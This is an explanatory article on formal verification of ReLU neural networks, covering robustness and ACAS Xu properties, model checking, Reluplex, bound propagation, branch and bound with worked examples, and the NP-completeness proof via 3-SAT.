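# Formal verification of neural networks and exhaustive model checking: what each can prove and how far each scales

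## Networks, properties and systems that change over time

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the trained network meets a written requirement on every input in a stated range. The idea comes from hardware and software verification. One of the main automatic methods in that field is model checking, which dates from the early 1980s and explores the states that a system can reach. Researchers began applying verification to networks once engineers considered using them in cars and aircraft. A network is trained on a finite number of examples, and a slight change to an input can produce an unexpected output. Inspecting the network's weights barely helps people predict when this will happen.

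### The network as a function

A feedforward network is a function f that turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers through a fixed sequence of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases B, and applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a verifier of the same name, writes the output of a layer as ReLU(WV + B), where V is the output of the previous layer. The final layer usually omits the ReLU so that the network's outputs can be negative. Each entry of a hidden layer is called a neuron. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during verification.

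Since f consists only of linear maps and ReLUs, it is piecewise linear, so its graph is made of flat pieces joined at their edges. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which has one input and two hidden neurons, computes the absolute value of x, whose graph has two straight pieces meeting at 0. A larger network can have an enormous number of pieces, and Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network has a given property is NP-complete.

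### Properties, proofs and counterexamples

A property is a statement of the form

for every input x, P(x) implies R(f(x)).

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, write a property using two conditions, P and R. P picks out the inputs of interest, and R states what the output must satisfy. Software engineers would call them the precondition and the postcondition. A single input for which P(x) is true and R(f(x)) is false is a counterexample, and it refutes the property.

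A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Neither implies the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but proves nothing, and many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they answer "unknown" in hard cases. A complete verifier can still run past any deadline its user sets.

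A claimed counterexample is easier to check than a claimed proof, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample and look at the output, whereas the proof depends on all of the verifier's reasoning. The annual competition for verifiers therefore puts the burden of proof on the tool that claims a violation, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the submitted input to see whether it violates the property.

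Running a network on a sample of inputs can find a counterexample, but it cannot prove the property. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, warned that testing can reveal bugs but never their absence. Suppose that one input in ten million violates a property. A tester who draws a million inputs at random has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no violation. A better search method is more likely to find a violation, but failing to find one still doesn't prove the property. One of the competition's benchmarks, SoundnessBench, contains properties in which the designers planted counterexamples that standard search methods struggle to find. It can therefore expose a verifier that treats a failed search as a proof.

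Dijkstra's warning has an exception, and the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that he discussed it himself. If a function has finitely many possible inputs, a tester can run it on all of them. A property is a claim about every input satisfying P, so if the function passes on all of those inputs, the test proves the property. This method is also sound and complete, because it either finds a violation or checks every input where one could occur.

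### Two properties: a digit and an aircraft

*MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on verifying compressed networks, includes a classifier of handwritten digits. Such a classifier has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, with grey values from 0 to 255, and ten outputs, one score for each digit. It predicts the digit with the highest score. Nobody can write down a condition P that is true of exactly the images that show a seven, so researchers usually ask for a weaker property called local robustness. Given an image a that the network classifies as a seven and a distance ε, P(x) requires every pixel of x to lie within ε of the same pixel of a, and R requires the score for seven to stay above the nine others. A counterexample is a slightly altered version of a that the network labels differently.

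A larger ε makes local robustness a stronger property. For one input to an aircraft network, Katz and colleagues found a counterexample at ε = 0.05 but proved the property at ε = 0.025. Both results apply only to the neighbourhood of that input. The property also does not require the original label to be correct. A network that classifies an image of a seven as a one is locally robust at that image if it gives every nearby image the same label.

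One can also check robustness for every input by placing two copies of the network side by side and requiring that nearby inputs always give similar outputs. The pair is itself a network, so the property keeps the same form, but the pair has twice as many neurons and an unrestricted input region. Katz and colleagues could prove the property only for small networks.

The aircraft network belongs to ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes near, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3.0 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. Its designers treated an encounter as a decision problem under uncertainty and computed a score for each advisory in each of many situations. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision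 Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the resulting table. Seven quantities define a situation, and the table holds five scores for each of 120 million situations, or 600 million numbers. It takes up more than two gigabytes, even after the designers reduced the original table by a factor of 180. They judged that a version for older certified avionics hardware should fit into less than about 120 megabytes.

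Julian and colleagues therefore trained a network to approximate the table. A single large one needed only 2.4 megabytes but took fifty times as long to consult. They then split the table by two of its seven quantities, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values) and the previous advisory (five values), and trained a small network for each of the 45 combinations. The remaining five quantities are the inputs:

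- the distance to the intruder;
- the angle at which the intruder lies, measured from the own aircraft's heading;
- the intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft's;
- the speed of the own aircraft;
- the speed of the intruder.

The 45 networks that became a standard benchmark each have six hidden layers, a total of 300 ReLU neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network outputs five scores, one per advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

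In ten million simulated encounters, a refined version of the small networks led to a near mid-air collision with probability 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, slightly below the table's 1.472 × 10⁻⁴. This is good evidence of how often near mid-air collisions happen across the simulated mix of encounters, but as Julian and colleagues point out, it does not guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state.

Unlike pixels, the inputs of ACAS Xu have physical units, and an engineer can write a rule that covers a meaningful region. One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for these networks concerns an intruder straight ahead and closing. P(x) holds when

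- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the intruder lies within 0.06 radians, about 3.4 degrees, of dead ahead;
- its heading differs from the own aircraft's by at least 3.10 radians, which is nearly a half-turn;
- the own aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

R requires that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. This means the system must not direct an aircraft to carry on when another is coming straight at it.

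The rule is weaker than it may seem. At those speeds the aircraft close the gap in under a second, so a turn would come too late unless they were at different heights, and R doesn't specify which way to turn. Jia and Rinard reasonably call these properties a sanity check. A network that broke the rule would be clearly faulty, but an aircraft guided by one that obeys it may still collide with something.

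Properties can also be wrong. Another of the ten properties required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 networks, then judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. A counterexample proves that the network violates the property as written, but someone still has to decide whether to change the network or the property.

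### Systems that change over time

Each of these properties concerns a single evaluation of a network, but an encounter between aircraft involves many evaluations. The system has one second to compute each advisory, the advisory alters the flight path, and the new positions become the next input. The previous advisory also determines which of the 45 networks computes the next one. Verifying a claim about the whole encounter therefore requires a description of how the positions and the advisory change from one step to the next.

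Computer scientists commonly model a system that changes over time as a transition system. *Principles of Model Checking* (2008), a textbook by Christel Baier and Joost-Pieter Katoen, defines this as a set S of states, a subset I of initial states, a relation that lists the allowed moves from one state to another, and a labelling L that assigns to each state the simple facts that are true in it. (The full definition also gives the moves names, called actions.) Their example is a drinks machine with four states: *pay*, *select*, *soda* and *beer*. The machine starts in *pay* and moves to *select* when it receives a coin. It then moves to *soda* or *beer*, and returns to *pay* after delivering the drink. The label "paid" is true in every state except *pay*, and "drink" is true only in *soda* and *beer*.

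A run is a sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows allowed moves. When a state allows several moves, as *select* does, the definition assigns them no probabilities. Any of them may happen, so a proof has to cover them all. This is convenient for modeling people whose choices the designer does not control, such as a customer or the pilot of the other aircraft.

A state is reachable if some run leads to it, and an invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state. *An introduction to model checking* (2008) gives the example of a lift whose cabin never leaves the range of legal floors. If a proposed invariant fails, one can demonstrate the failure with a finite run that ends in a state that violates the condition.

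A liveness property requires that something eventually happens. For the same lift, every request must eventually be served. Only an infinite run can violate this property, because after any finite wait the cabin may still come. In one such run, the cabin shuttles for ever between the second and third floors while somebody waits on the first.

A system can satisfy every invariant its designer thought of and still be useless. Baier and Katoen describe the traffic lights of two crossing roads, each of which must wait for the other before it can change. If both start red, neither ever changes. The invariant "the lights are never both green" holds, but no car can cross. The liveness property "each light eventually turns green" fails if the stuck system is treated as staying in its state forever.

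### What "every" ranges over

Verification always makes a claim about every case, and the methods differ in what the cases are.

In the head-on rule for ACAS Xu, the inputs that satisfy P form a continuous region. Distance can take any value between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, so there are infinitely many inputs, and nobody can run the network on each one. A verifier has to reason about whole sets of inputs at once.

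The cases can also be the members of a finite set. Jia and Rinard put a rounding step in front of an aircraft network so that only inputs on a fixed grid reach it. The number of inputs to check is then at most the number of grid points. A finite set can still be too large to check one by one. For example, 784 pixels with 256 grey values each allow about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different images.

When an aircraft encounter lasts many seconds, a proof must cover the system's possible runs, including both the aircraft's movement and the network's outputs.

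A proof for a continuous region also covers any finite set of points inside it, provided that the proof and the running program use the same arithmetic. Checking a finite set of points does not prove the property for the whole region, because the network may behave irregularly between them. Katz and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier method that replaced the neighbourhood of an input with a finite set of points. Results about individual inputs carry over less directly to runs of the system. A network can satisfy every advisory rule and still steer an aircraft into a collision over the course of a minute. It can also violate a rule harmlessly if no run ever produces the input where the violation occurs. For some systems, depending on how the inputs arise, checking every input and checking every run are the same computation.

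### An example network

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is small enough to work through by hand under each method:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The hidden layer has a weight matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and no biases, and the output layer adds the two results. P(x) requires both x1 and x2 to lie between −1 and 1, and R requires the output y to be at most 2.5.

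At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.25, the neurons receive 0.75 and 0.25 and the output is 1, well below the limit, but this checks only one point. Each neuron's input is positive in one part of the square and negative in another, so no single linear formula gives y over the whole square. A complete verifier must either prove that y is at most 2.5 everywhere in the square or find a point where it is not.

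## How a complete verifier decides a property over continuous inputs

A complete verifier negates the property and searches for a counterexample, which for the example network is a point in the square where y exceeds 2.5. Researchers call this search problem a query. The answer "satisfiable" (SAT) means that a counterexample exists, and "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) means that the property holds.

Most properties reduce to the sign of a single number. For the digit classifier, this number is the score for seven minus the score for another digit, and the verifier checks this margin for each of the nine other digits. Shmuel and Katz (2026) note in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* that one can rewrite any common query as a query about a network with one output.

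### Fixing the state of every ReLU

Let z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 be the inputs of the example's two hidden neurons, and let h1 and h2 be their outputs, so that y = h1 + h2. A ReLU neuron is active when z ≥ 0, which gives h = z, and inactive when z ≤ 0, which gives h = 0. Both cases can include z = 0 because the two formulas agree there.

Once a verifier fixes the state of every neuron, nothing non-linear remains. The output is a linear formula in the inputs, and each fixed state adds a linear inequality that marks out where the formula applies. Finding the largest y is then a linear program, which means maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves such problems quickly. The example has four cases:

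| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Where this happens | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four triangular regions together cover the square, and y never exceeds 2 in any of them, so the property holds. This procedure decides any property of a ReLU network that one can write with linear inequalities, but each extra neuron can double the number of cases. Practical verifiers therefore try to settle many cases at once.

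### Reluplex

Reluplex avoids case splits by postponing them. It is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. It builds on the simplex method for linear programs, which keeps a value for every variable. When a value falls outside its permitted range, the simplex method changes it and adjusts other variables so the linear equations stay true.

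A ReLU is not a linear equation, so Reluplex treats the input z and the output h of each neuron as separate variables. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a paper on verifying convolutional networks, explains that these variables may temporarily violate h = max(0, z), and the algorithm repairs the violations as it runs.

Suppose the query is to find a point in the square with y ≥ 2.5. Reluplex could begin with x1 = x2 = 0, h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.5. These values satisfy all the linear constraints, since h1 + h2 = 2.5, but z1 and z2 are both 0, so neither neuron's output matches its input. Raising z1 to 2 repairs neuron 1. This forces x1 = x2 = 1, so z2 stays at 0 while h2 is still 0.5. Lowering x2 to 0.5 repairs neuron 2, but it also lowers z1 to 1.5, which no longer matches h1 = 2.

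These repairs might find a solution without any case splits if one existed, but this query has none, so the repairs could go on forever. When a neuron keeps needing repair, Reluplex splits the query into one where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive. With both neurons active, for example, the linear constraints give y = 2·x1 ≤ 2, and the simplex method detects that this contradicts y ≥ 2.5.

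Katz and colleagues reported that Reluplex could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. Its successor, Marabou, is still in use, and the ideas in two of the 2026 papers discussed below were tested in it.

### ReLUs as binary variables

Mixed-integer programming keeps all the cases in one problem. It represents the state of each neuron by a variable a that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose that z always lies between a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u, with ℓ < 0 < u. Four inequalities then describe the ReLU exactly:

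- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − ℓ·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z this gives h = z, and h ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the third inequality and h ≥ 0 give h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. For neuron 1 of the example, ℓ = −2 and u = 2, so the last two inequalities become h1 ≤ 2·a1 and h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2·(1 − a1). A mixed-integer solver that maximises y under these constraints returns 2.

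Such a solver usually begins by letting each binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an ordinary linear program whose maximum is at least as high as the true one. The solver then fixes the binary variables one by one until the two maxima agree. How well this works depends on ℓ and u. With the tight bounds of −2 and 2, the first linear program gives y ≤ 3, whereas with the valid but loose bounds of −10 and 10, it gives y ≤ 11.

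Because mixed-integer solvers scale poorly to large networks, *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) tries an exact encoding without binary variables. It writes a ReLU's input as z = p − q and its output as h = p, where p and q are non-negative and pq = 0. This last constraint forces at least one of them to be 0, which reproduces the ReLU's two states. It also makes the problem non-linear, so a solver may return a point that is only locally optimal. Any solution still corresponds to a real evaluation of the network, so it can supply a counterexample. The method relies on bound propagation to prove that no counterexample exists, because a local optimum can't show this.

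### Bounding all the cases at once

Bound propagation computes a range for every neuron and, from these, a range for the output. In its simplest form it uses interval arithmetic. Since x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2. Each h therefore lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The bound of 4 is far too high because it adds the largest h1, which occurs only at (1, 1), to the largest h2, which occurs only at (1, −1).

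Linear relaxation retains some of the connection between the neurons. If ℓ is zero or more, the neuron is always active and h = z. If u is zero or less, it is always inactive and h = 0. Only an unstable neuron, with ℓ < 0 < u, needs an approximation. Its graph between ℓ and u consists of two line segments, and the smallest convex region that contains both is a triangle with corners (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle's upper edge gives the bound

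h ≤ u·(z − ℓ) / (u − ℓ).

Letting a take fractional values in the mixed-integer encoding gives the same bound. The inequality h ≤ u·a means that a is at least h/u, and substituting h/u for a in the last inequality gives the formula above.

For both neurons in the example, ℓ = −2 and u = 2, so h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two bounds gives

y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The terms in x2 cancel, which interval arithmetic could not exploit. But 3 is still more than 2.5, so the property remains undecided.

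α-CROWN, one of the most widely used methods of this kind, extends the calculation to many layers. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, describe three steps for each layer. The method first uses the bounds from earlier layers to compute ℓ and u for each neuron. It then replaces each ReLU by a straight line that bounds it from above or below, whichever the sign of its coefficient requires. Finally it substitutes the formula for z in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and it continues backwards until only the network's inputs remain.

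This leaves a linear function of the inputs, c1·x1 + … + cn·xn plus a constant. If each input can vary by up to ε in either direction from a central value, the function's minimum is its value at the centre minus ε·(|c1| + … + |cn|). The whole calculation needs no linear programming and is mostly matrix multiplication, which a graphics processor can do for many subproblems in parallel.

The α in α-CROWN is the slope of the lower line. The line h = α·z stays below the ReLU for any α between 0 and 1, and the best slope depends on the quantity being bounded. In the example, setting α = 1 for both neurons gives the lower bound y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≥ −2, while α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. The best slopes for a large network can't be known in advance, so α-CROWN adjusts them by numerical optimisation. Every slope it tries gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time.

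Bound propagation is sound because the lines enclose the ReLU everywhere between ℓ and u, so the final bound holds for every input in the region. It is incomplete because the triangle also contains points that the network never produces. At the input (1, 0), where z1 = z2 = 1, the relaxation allows h1 = h2 = 1.5 and thus y = 3, but the network outputs 2. The verifier has to answer "unknown" because a bound of 3 cannot distinguish a network that reaches 3 from one that never exceeds 2.

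Narrow misses of this kind occur in very small networks. Shmuel and Katz built a network with two inputs and five hidden neurons whose output is never negative. DeepPoly, a standard bound-propagation method, could only prove that the output is at least −0.15.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes approximations that prevent a proof. If the bounds leave a problem undecided, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, creates one subproblem where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive, and computes new bounds for each. Repeated splitting produces a tree of subproblems. Most modern verifiers combine case splitting and bound propagation in this way, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026).

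The proof for the example network has five steps:

1. On the whole square, the relaxation gives y ≤ 3. This is undecided, so the verifier splits neuron 1.
2. If neuron 1 is inactive, h1 = 0 and y = h2 ≤ 2, which settles this branch.
3. If neuron 1 is active, h1 = x1 + x2. The relaxation of neuron 2 gives y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3. This is undecided, so the verifier splits neuron 2.
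4. If neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive, y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.
5. If both are active, y = 2·x1 ≤ 2.

Steps 2, 4 and 5 are the leaves of the tree, and together they cover the square, so y ≤ 2.5 everywhere. The verifier needed three leaves instead of four because the bound in step 2 held whether neuron 2 was active or inactive. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, a good bound near the top of the tree can settle an enormous number of cases.

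The same search can find counterexamples. When a bound fails to prove the property, the verifier can run the actual network on an input where the bound reaches its worst value. In step 1, (1, 0) is such an input. The network outputs 2 there, so the input is not a counterexample. If the property had required y ≤ 1.9, this input would have refuted it and ended the search.

α,β-CROWN is a leading verifier that applies branch and bound on graphics processors. It first runs an attack that searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation on the whole problem, and only starts splitting if both fail. The β in its name refers to the way it uses the inequalities that the splits add.

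These inequalities can be essential. Suppose that the property for the example is y ≥ −0.5, and consider the leaf in which both neurons are active, where y = 2·x1. Over the whole square, 2·x1 falls as low as −2, which proves nothing. But the leaf contains only inputs with z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0. Subtracting non-negative multiples of z1 and z2 can only lower the value, so

y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2)

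for any β1 and β2 that are zero or more. With β1 = β2 = 1, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, which proves y ≥ 0. α,β-CROWN adjusts the β values in the same way as the slopes.

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because it has finitely many cases. Every split fixes one more neuron as active or inactive, so a network with K neurons cannot produce a branch with more than K splits. Once every neuron is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program decides exactly whether the branch contains a counterexample. If both halves of a split are free of counterexamples, so is the problem that was split, because every input makes the neuron either active or inactive.

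The argument requires an exact answer once all K neurons are fixed. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard pseudocode, in which the verifier reports a violation if the bound is still negative at that point. This is correct only if the bound accounts for all the inequalities that the splits added. A verifier that ignored them would stop at the bound of −2 in the last example and report a violation that does not exist.

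### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

A verifier can also split the input region. Halving the range of one input narrows the bounds on every neuron that depends on it, so a single split may stabilise many neurons. Each piece is still a box, which suits bound propagation. The simplest rule, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes, is to halve the input with the widest range, but this ignores how the network uses each input. A better rule estimates how much splitting each input would improve the bound and splits the one with the largest estimate.

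On the example, input splitting needs three leaves to complete the proof, the same number as neuron splitting. Cutting x1 at 0 leaves z1 and z2 between −2 and 1 in the left half, where the relaxation gives y ≤ 4/3. In the right half they lie between −1 and 2, and the bound is 8/3, or about 2.67. Cutting the right half again at x1 = 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4.

The property y ≤ 2 is true but leaves no margin. The three leaves of the neuron-splitting proof already prove it, but input splitting with the same relaxation never finishes. However small the boxes become, one of them contains the corner (1, 1), where z2 = 0. Neuron 2 is unstable on that box, and the relaxation gives an upper bound slightly above 2. When a property holds with some margin, small enough boxes are always enough to prove it, because the relaxation error shrinks with the box.

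The number of inputs usually determines whether splitting inputs or splitting neurons works better. Halving the range of each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network once produces 32 boxes, while doing the same for each pixel of a 784-pixel image would produce about 10²³⁶. Li, Song and Li therefore regard input splitting as effective for small control networks but impractical for images, where verifiers split neurons instead (*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, 2026).

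### Choosing the next split

A poor choice of which neuron to split near the top of the tree makes the verifier repeat the same work in both halves, so much recent research concerns how to choose. BaBSR, a common method, scores each unstable neuron by a quick estimate of how much splitting it would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching, the default in α,β-CROWN, uses such scores to shortlist neurons, then simulates splitting each one and picks the best.

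Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extend the simulation to two splits in succession. Because this takes a lot of computation, they use it only near the top of the tree and then return to a method that needs less. In Marabou, they score a split by the number of other neurons it stabilises. If it stabilises a neurons in one half and b in the other, the score is a·b/(a + b + 1), which favours splits that make both halves easier. A split that stabilises five neurons in each half scores 2.3, while one that stabilises nine and one scores 0.8.

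The largest reported gain from lookahead is 57 per cent more problems solved, on a set of 235 problems where Marabou with BaBSR solved 30 without lookahead and 47 with it. Other lookahead settings solved between 36 and 47 of that set. On four sets of 500 digit-recognition problems each, the same combination solved nine, five and six more problems on three sets and one fewer on the other. In α,β-CROWN, which already simulates single splits, lookahead increased the number of problems solved from 617 to 619 out of 1,072. It also made the verifier faster by an average of 15 to 24 per cent on problems that needed branch and bound.

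Simulation takes time even when the problem is easy. One query that Marabou had solved in 0.22 seconds took 2.48 seconds with lookahead, while the time for a hard one fell from 538 seconds to 66. The method is most useful when the search is likely to be long.

Li, Song and Li use the failed bound to choose which neuron to split. They take the network input at which the bound is worst and measure how far each neuron's relaxation exceeds the true ReLU there. In their illustration, one neuron's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4. At the chosen network input, the wider neuron receives 8 and its relaxation is too high by 1, while the narrower one receives 0 and its relaxation is too high by 2. Splitting the narrower neuron therefore removes more of the error that blocked the proof, although a rule based on width would split the wider one.

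The new score multiplies this gap by the neuron's influence on the output bound. It counts only errors in the upper line, because optimising α already adjusts the lower one. On one image network, the average number of branches fell from 1,699 with BaBSR to 8 with the new score. On a wider network, the average rose from 33,533 to 52,884, although the new score needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83 per cent of the problems. A few very hard problems dominate such averages. Even with BaBSR, half of the problems on the first network needed at most one branch.

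A verifier can also save time by not computing bounds at every level. Ren and colleagues observed that the bound usually improves steadily along a branch, so their method extrapolates from earlier values to predict how many splits a proof will need. The verifier makes all those splits at once and corrects the prediction if it was wrong. On 500 image-classification problems, this reduced α,β-CROWN's average time by 17 to 29 per cent, depending on the network. In the worst case, it took 17 per cent longer because the method predicted too many splits.

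### Tighter bounds

Better bounds reduce the number of splits a verifier needs. The triangle relaxation treats each neuron separately, which limits how tight its bounds can be, even with the best choice of lines. A multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities that involve several neurons at once. In the example, h1 + h2 ≤ 2 holds for every input, and adding this inequality to the relaxation would prove the property without any split.

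One way to find such inequalities is to consider every combination of active and inactive states for a few neurons, compute a bound for each combination, and keep the weakest bound. For the example, this means examining the four cases in the table at the start while building the relaxation, instead of in the search tree. The extra computation is worthwhile if one joint inequality then helps in many branches.

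Shmuel and Katz limit the computation by choosing only two or three neurons at a time, using scores like those that verifiers use to choose splits. They run the procedure once, before Marabou starts splitting. On their network with five hidden neurons, the procedure raises the lower bound on the output from −0.15 to 0.1, which proves that the output is never negative.

They then tested it on 344 local robustness queries for digit classifiers, with a limit of almost four hours per query. Marabou solved 202 with its usual bounds. Adding joint inequalities for a few selected neurons raised that to 301, but adding them for nearly all neurons lowered it to 94 because computing them took too long. The improvement varied by network. On one with eight layers of 100 neurons, the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98 out of 100, but on another it stayed at 18 out of 36. Many easy queries also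 took longer than with the usual bounds.

Chiu and colleagues address a different source of error, which arises when the input region is a ball. The region is a box if local robustness limits each pixel separately, and a ball if it limits the changed image's total distance from the original (the square root of the sum of squared changes). α-CROWN computes a separate range for each neuron in a layer, which amounts to enclosing the possible values in a box. The corners of the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, and the bounds have to cover the extra space.

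Their method tracks how each layer stretches and rotates the region, instead of relying only on the enclosing box. On five networks for recognising digits and small photographs, they report a gain in verified accuracy of 17 to 57.5 per cent over earlier methods. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. These gains apply to ball-shaped regions; ordinary bound propagation was already effective for boxes.

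### What "unsatisfiable" proves

For the example network, the answer "unsatisfiable" is a theorem about real numbers: no x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 satisfy

ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) > 2.5.

In general, the theorem means that no real vector x satisfies P(x) while f(x) violates R. Here f is the function that the network's stored weights and biases define under exact arithmetic. The theorem covers the infinitely many points in the region, including those that no computer could represent. A program that runs the network rounds its results, so it computes a slightly different function.

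Retraining the network changes f, so the proof no longer applies, however small the change in the weights. The proof also depends on the query having the intended meaning. If somebody mistypes a limit so that no input satisfies P, the query is unsatisfiable for every network. Testing P on a few inputs that should satisfy it would catch this mistake.

An unsatisfiable answer doesn't show how close the output comes to the limit. The neuron-splitting proof for y ≤ 2.5 also shows that y never exceeds 2, but the input-splitting proof shows only that y never exceeds 2.4, which is enough. To find the margin, an engineer has to run further queries with stricter limits or have the verifier continue until its upper bound, which falls to 2 in the example, equals the output at some actual input.

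## Why the worst-case cost is exponential

In a network with K unstable neurons, branch and bound may need up to 2^K leaves. Better bounds and better splits reduce this number on many problems, but there are strong reasons in complexity theory to believe that no algorithm can solve every verification problem quickly.

The main reason is that deciding a query is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in time at most some fixed power of the problem's length. An NP-complete problem belongs to NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm in half a century of trying, and most researchers believe none exists.

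### Turning a formula into a network

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X1 or X2 or not X3", and the question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 how to turn such a formula into a ReLU network, so that a verifier could solve 3-SAT. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired two errors in that proof and showed that the result holds even for networks with a single hidden layer.

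Their network has one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes one hidden neuron. For the clause above, this neuron computes

ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − (1 − x3)).

If at least one part of the clause is true, the amounts subtracted total at least 1 and the neuron outputs 0. If all three parts are false, it outputs 1. A satisfying assignment therefore sets every clause neuron to 0.

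However, the inputs can be any real numbers. If every input is 0.5, the three parts of any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause neuron outputs 0 whatever the formula is. The network needs a second device that forces the inputs to 0 or 1. For each variable, Sälzer and Lange add two neurons that together compute

ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5),

which is the distance from x to 0.5. When x lies between 0 and 1, this distance is at most 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only at the two ends.

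The network's output y is the sum of these distances minus the sum of the clause neurons. For a formula with d variables and m clauses, y is at most d/2, and it equals d/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. With the single clause above, y is 1.5 at the satisfying assignment (1, 0, 1), 0.5 at the failing assignment (0, 0, 1), and 0 at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

The property to verify is that y < d/2 whenever all inputs lie between 0 and 1. A counterexample is a satisfying assignment, so the property holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For a formula with d variables and m clauses, the network has 2d + m hidden neurons. A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses therefore gives a network with 50 inputs and 300 hidden neurons. An ACAS Xu network has the same number of hidden neurons but only five inputs.

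The 2017 proof included a constraint that was meant to force each input x towards 0 or 1. It required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) to lie between 0 and a small number ε. Sälzer and Lange noticed that every x between 0 and 1 satisfies this constraint. At x = 0.5, for example, the sum is 0. Setting every input to 0.5 would therefore have satisfied all the constraints for every formula. Katz and colleagues corrected the error in a later version of their paper.

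### Short certificates

The other half of the proof shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used a counterexample as the certificate. But a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they did not show that a counterexample with few digits always exists.

Sälzer and Lange use a different certificate, which lists whether each neuron is active or inactive. To check it, a computer solves one linear program, as it would for one row of the example network's table. This also fills the gap in the earlier argument, because if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one that is not much longer to write down than the program itself. Every violated property therefore has a reasonably short counterexample.

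The argument works for any piecewise linear activation function, and for conditions P and R that combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". It also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed limit while the rest of the network grows, a verifier can try every list in polynomial time.

No comparable certificate is known for properties that hold. A verifier's proof may have to include every leaf of its search tree, and most researchers doubt that a short proof always exists.

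Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard even if every weight and bias must be one of three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. It also stays NP-hard when each ReLU has only one input with a non-zero weight, provided the network may also contain neurons without a ReLU.

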